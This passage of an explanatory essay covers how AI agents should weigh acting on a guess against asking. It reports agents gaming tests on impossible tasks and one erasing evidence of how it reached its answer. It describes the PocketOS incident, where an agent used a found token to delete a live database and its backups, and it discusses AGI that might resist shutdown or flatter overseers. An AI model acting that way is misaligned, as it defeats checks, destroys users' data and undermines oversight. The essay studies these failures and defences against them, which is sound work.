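| Option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Prompt states what the agent may touch | Claude Code | 17.1% | 0.0% |

The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and "pass all tests". An agent can't do both on an impossible task, so one that cheated had some excuse. A second prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt worked much better because it told agents to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape their code to fit it.

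Giving agents the option to hand the task over instead of passing the tests reduced cheating, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues also cut successful cheating to nearly zero by hiding the tests, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance and stopped the crudest hacks, but it didn't stop agents from writing special rules for particular cases.

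OpenAI likewise found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the cybersecurity benchmark could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, which were missing during the incident.

But instructions do not always work. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after its programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds. In the same study, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then erased evidence of how it reached its answer.

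Changing the training could address the cause. In one technique, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that a hack is acceptable. If the model then hacks, it is following its instructions, so rewarding the hack does not also train it to defy them. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, because models can still carry unwanted behaviour into other situations.

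Developers can also change what earns a reward. If a grader gives nothing for correctly reporting that the tests are wrong, any hack that sometimes passes them will earn more on average than an honest report. OpenAI is adding graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI has not yet published results for them, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model that stops only to satisfy the grader would score as well in training as one that stops because the user would want it to.

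## When should a system act on its guess, and when should it ask?

If developers reward agents for asking, they may get agents that ask about everything. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, worked out how to weigh asking against acting in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test case was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

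The right choice depends on that probability and on how much each possible result is worth to the user. Horvitz put the results on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are invented:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected values are:

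- acting: 1.0 × p + 0 × (1 − p)
- asking: 0.9 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p)
- doing nothing: 0.4 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p)

LookOut should choose whichever is highest. With these values, it should do nothing when p is below about 29%, ask when p is between about 29% and 89%, and act when p is higher. If it could not ask, it should switch from doing nothing to acting at 62.5%.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar may cover nothing important. If that raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, LookOut should start acting at 75% instead of 89%. Horvitz also noted that a user absorbed in other work will mind an unwanted action more, which raises the threshold, and that a user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing, which lowers it. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Teitelman's early version of DWIM also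 had two confidence levels, but his users had to choose them without a theory of what they should be.

LookOut could also do only part of a task. If it could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz thought that doing a smaller task correctly was often better than guessing at the whole task, because the user then had less to undo.

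### A rule for commands

LookOut offered help that nobody had requested, so doing nothing was often best. A user who gives a command wants something done, so the system usually has to choose between acting on the most likely reading and asking first.

Suppose the guess is right with probability p. Acting on it costs nothing extra if it is right and a certain amount if it is wrong, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong act. Asking costs the user a little time either way. If the user's answer settles the matter, the assistant should ask when:

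(1 − p) × cost of a wrong act > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant guesses right 95% of the time, and the user needs six seconds to answer a question. If the assistant wrongly corrects a typing error, the user needs 60 seconds to undo the change. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.05 × 60 = 3 seconds, which is less than the time needed to answer the question, so the assistant should make the correction. If it deletes the wrong files and the user needs 600 minutes to rebuild them, the expected loss is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes, or 300 times the time needed to answer the question, so the assistant should ask first.

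Rearranging the rule gives the accuracy the assistant needs before it can act without asking:

p > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wrong act)

This is 90% for the typing error and about 99.98% for the deletion. The table adds a case in between, a set of wrong edits scattered through a long document. It shows how the expected loss in minutes falls as the assistant's guesses improve. The assistant should ask wherever the expected loss is above 0.1 minutes.

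| Act | Cost if wrong | Right 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typing error | 1 minute | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Edit a long document | 20 minutes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Delete files | 600 minutes | 30 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

An assistant whose guesses improve from 95% to 99.9% accuracy can stop asking about the document, but it still has to ask about the files. Better guessing therefore removes many questions but leaves those where a mistake would do serious damage. If nobody could rebuild the files, almost no level of accuracy would be high enough for the assistant to act without asking.

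A system can also ask less often if its mistakes are easy to reverse. If deleted files go to a recycle bin and the user can restore them in a minute, an assistant that is right 95% of the time doesn't need to ask before deleting them. Teitelman took this approach with UNDO.

### What agents do when something is missing

An agent can follow this rule only if it notices that it is guessing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on long tasks by removing information that the agents needed. They took tasks that models could already do, at least in part, from three benchmarks and prepared them in three steps.

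1. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces and scored each piece for how much the task depended on it and how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces concerned the goal, the limits on how to reach it, the files or data to use, or background knowledge.
2. The model deleted one or two pieces, favouring those that mattered and were hard to guess.
3. Agents attempted the result several times. If they always failed, the missing piece was essential. If they always succeeded in the same way, they could infer it. The researchers discarded versions that had turned into a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

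This produced 285 incomplete tasks. Five models tried them with and without a tool for asking the user a question. Another language model, given the original instructions, played the user. It answered questions about the missing pieces and told the agent to use its judgement about anything else. The table shows the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use various software tools. A model succeeded at a task if at least one of its three attempts did.

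| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking helped every model a good deal, but none got back to its original score, even though they could get the missing facts by asking. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt and usually more than once, so it gained less than half as much per question as the others. A language model judged that 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts with questions included unnecessary ones.

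The pattern was different for software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing from it, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. An agent repairing code can often find a missing fact in the code itself, which may be why most models didn't ask. But GPT-5.2's result suggests that they should have asked more.

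Sonnet 4.5 did ask fewer questions when told that the user was busy. In separate runs on the MCP-Atlas tasks, the researchers told it either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was too busy to disturb except to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts in each condition, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. It completed an average of 65% of the steps with the waiting user and 56% with the busy one. The 142 extra questions improved completion less than half as much per question as the first 124, so the model seems to have kept the more useful questions when it had to choose.

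But the study did not vary how much harm a mistake would do, which is the other side of Horvitz's comparison. It counted a slightly wrong table and a destructive action equally as failures, so the results don't show whether models ask more when the potential harm is greater. Newer models have also replaced all five that were tested.

In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. The vague versions could be especially hard, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption where a missing detail might have prompted them to ask. This finding applies directly to ordinary requests, because people rarely leave an obvious gap and instead write "the file" when they know which one they mean.

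### Answering more than one reading

Sometimes an assistant can avoid both guessing and asking by answering each reading of a request. If someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to reply with both lists, each labelled with the reading it is based on, so the user can pick one.

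They used reinforcement learning with two rewards. For an ambiguous question, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model included, so giving two out of three earned two thirds. For a clear question, the reward was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so adding one needless alternative to the right answer halved the reward. The training examples had to list all the valid answers to each question, but not its different readings.

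The trained model, which had only 4 billion parameters, gave every valid answer to ambiguous database questions 74.1% of the time. Before training, the same model did so 3.8% of the time when prompted to look for several readings. A model with 235 billion parameters did so 18.3% of the time with the same prompt. Three people checked a sample of the labels and judged that about nine in ten matched the answers they accompanied.

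When asked clear questions about a passage of text, the trained model nearly always included the right answer, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct, because it had learned to treat clear questions as ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety matters, extra answers are better than a silent wrong guess. That is reasonable when the answers are two short lists of films, but less so when they are ten pages of analysis for each of four readings.

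When an order to delete something has two readings, an assistant can show what each would delete before acting on either. The office worker could look at two lists of invoices, one for each reading, and see that one includes the disputed invoices.

### Tracing an action to the user's words

Developers can also have separate software check an agent's actions before they take effect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a checker that ignores actions that only read information and puts the rest through three tests. It tries to trace each of these actions back to something the user said or the agent found out. If it can't, it blocks the action, and the agent can then ask the user.

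| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does this tool do what the task needs? | The user wants to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent opens the tool for sending money |
| Does each detail come from the user's words or from earlier results? | The user says $30, and the agent enters $300 |
| Is this the only action that the context supports? | The user says to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it |

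A detail need not appear word for word. For example, the checker can accept $1,700 if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. For the last test, a language model looks for possible actions without seeing the agent's proposal, because seeing it might lead the model to find reasons to agree.

To get examples of unjustified actions, one study gave GPT-5 tasks that left out necessary information. In 148 of the 182 cases the study kept, GPT-5 took an action that the request did not support. The tasks were chosen to elicit guesses, and GPT-5 is now an old model, but the rate is still high.

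The researchers then compared their checker with a language model that only judged whether each action matched what the user wanted, using 11 models for both. On the GPT-5 examples, the judge missed 44.3% of the wrong actions and the checker missed 2.1%. On a set of office tasks with a wider mix of errors, the judge missed 32.4% and the checker 18.7%. The checker also interrupted fewer of the office tasks that were going well, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. It interrupted slightly more often than the judge on the GPT-5 examples with nothing wrong, but there were only 34 of these, too few to show which interrupts less.

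The checker makes between three and four calls to a language model for each case, at an average cost of about one cent. It does not check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. It also relies on the agent's own plan, so it can approve every step of a mistaken plan.

The checker can also miss mistakes and omissions in the command itself, because She et al. built it to catch an agent's unsupported assumptions. If the office worker types the wrong year, the year still comes straight from her own words. If she doesn't mention the disputed invoices, the checker can't trace them. The tool and the year are right, and the context may support only one action. The checker would probably allow the deletion in both cases.

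### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. The agent used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such deletions.

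When Jer Crane, the founder, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied, "I guessed instead of verifying," according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. The reply may well be accurate, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model can write a plausible confession without any record of why it acted. The Verge advises caution for the same reason.

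Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway stored backups on the same volume as the data and let a single call erase that volume without asking for confirmation. The error should have stayed within staging, a test copy of the service, but the token also worked on the live service.

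OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Counting only the outage, and assuming a question would have taken six seconds, the agent should have been more than 99.99% sure it was right before deleting the volume without asking. In September, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported a similar case, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

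### Do what I mean and check

The alignment researcher Seth Herd has proposed making this kind of checking part of an AI's central goal. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd called the goal "do what I mean and check". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason about anything people can.) The AI would follow the instructions of particular people, whom Herd calls its principals, as they meant them. It would check with them when it was unsure what they meant or when the action would have large effects.

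Herd thinks a system should behave like a good employee. When her boss first asks her to prepare a report, she tells him which report she has in mind, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. If he tells her to increase sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers from another. Even if she is certain that he needs a holiday, she asks before clearing his calendar for a month, because he would dislike having that decided for him. If he wants a European division, she brings him a plan before she spends the budget, because such a large commitment would limit what he could ask for next.

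In Gabriel's terms, this AI follows intentions and stops short of preferences, interests and values. It learns what people mean by what they say, and leaves them to decide what they want. Herd gave several reasons for thinking this easier than giving an AI good values of its own:

- Nobody has to settle what is good for humanity before switching the machine on. People can decide as they go, starting with the easier questions.
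- Language models already understand most of what people mean, and the AI can ask about the rest.
- People can correct their mistakes. They can tell the AI to stop, ask how it would interpret an order, and retrain it if they dislike the answer. An AI that is only roughly willing to follow instructions could help them find out where it falls short.
- Developers are likely to try it anyway, because it keeps them in control and customers want AI that does what they ask.

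The argument depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to have these conversations. It also assumes that the AI actually tries to follow instructions, so it doesn't answer Bensinger's objection about the "do" in "do what I mean". Herd himself thought a pause in development would probably be wiser than building such a machine soon.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought developers were even more likely to try this, but that it would be harder than he had expected. Training rewards a model for completing the instruction it has just received, and a capable AI that cares most about fetching the coffee has a reason to resist anyone who tells it to stop. Developers could make it care more about the next instruction, but then it might resist being switched off, because it would never receive one. Herd tentatively suggested that the AI should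 put shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second, and its current task last, though he admitted that this felt like "a clumsy hack".

The AI would also have to know whose instructions count, but people can impersonate its principals or trick it into obeying strangers. It would obey foolish and malicious principals too, and this becomes more dangerous as more people control such machines. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd worried that an AI with a memory could reason about these conflicting aims and settle on an interpretation nobody had predicted.

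He still preferred following instructions to instilling values as the goal for the first such systems. He thought checking would avoid many of the literal genie's problems, but that having an AI predict the results of a major request before carrying it out would help only as far as its predictions were good.

### Where checking fails

The rule for asking uses the chance that a guess is right, but an agent can only estimate that chance. Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure which files to delete, but agents that feel this sure are right 95% of the time. If a wrong guess would lose 600 minutes of work, the agent calculates an expected loss of 0.06 minutes and goes ahead, when the actual expected loss is 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 made this kind of error with Literal Lisa's building instructions.

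For this reason, requiring confirmation for certain actions, such as deleting a database, is probably safer, however confident the agent is. The requirement works best when the software that carries out the action enforces it. Crane complained that Railway had no such requirement. People will sometimes have to confirm a deletion that was obviously fine, but the requirement still protects them when the model is certain and wrong.

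The person who answers is not perfectly reliable either. If people catch only a fraction r of the wrong guesses put to them, the expected loss after asking is:

cost of asking + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × cost of a wrong act

In the deletion example, someone who always notices a mistake reduces the loss from 30 minutes to 0.1. Someone who notices half of them reduces it to 15.1 minutes, and someone who clicks "yes" almost without looking and notices one in ten reduces it only to 27.1. Asking is worth the six seconds in all three cases, but it gives the last person very little protection.

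Better inference may make habitual approval more of a problem. If an agent that is right 95% of the time asks before every deletion, the right answer is "no" one time in twenty. At 99.9%, it is one in a thousand, and a person who has approved several hundred deletions in a row has little reason to read the next request carefully. A question that states the unexpected fact, such as "The tax dispute is still open; delete these anyway?", is harder to approve by habit than "Proceed?". The experiments on clarification provide little evidence about this, because the simulated user in the tests by Pu and colleagues never gets tired or bored.

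When a user didn't answer, DWIM usually took the silence as a yes. LookOut waited, longer if it calculated that the user probably wanted help, then took the silence as a no, apologised and withdrew. Treating silence as a no is safer when a mistake would do serious harm. But an agent working overnight may then stop at ten in the evening and wait until morning for an answer. It can reduce the delay by doing the work that doesn't depend on the answer, much as LookOut opened the right week when it couldn't identify the day.

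A person may also read the question carefully and be unable to judge it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a version of this problem in the comments on *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. Nobody can quickly check the answers to some questions, such as whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable AI. On such questions, an AI could tell people what they want to hear, and might even believe it. Byrnes doubted that instructing it to tell the truth would help people who were not strongly motivated to hear unwelcome things. Herd replied that fairly sensible people would probably control the most powerful systems, and that the advice would improve as the AI did, but he did not claim to know whether that would be enough.

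The problem doesn't require a superintelligence. Suppose the agent at PocketOS had asked, "Delete the staging volume to clear the credential error?" Crane might well have agreed, because the question would have contained the same mistake as the action. The agent would have had to look at what was on the volume before it could ask a question he could judge.
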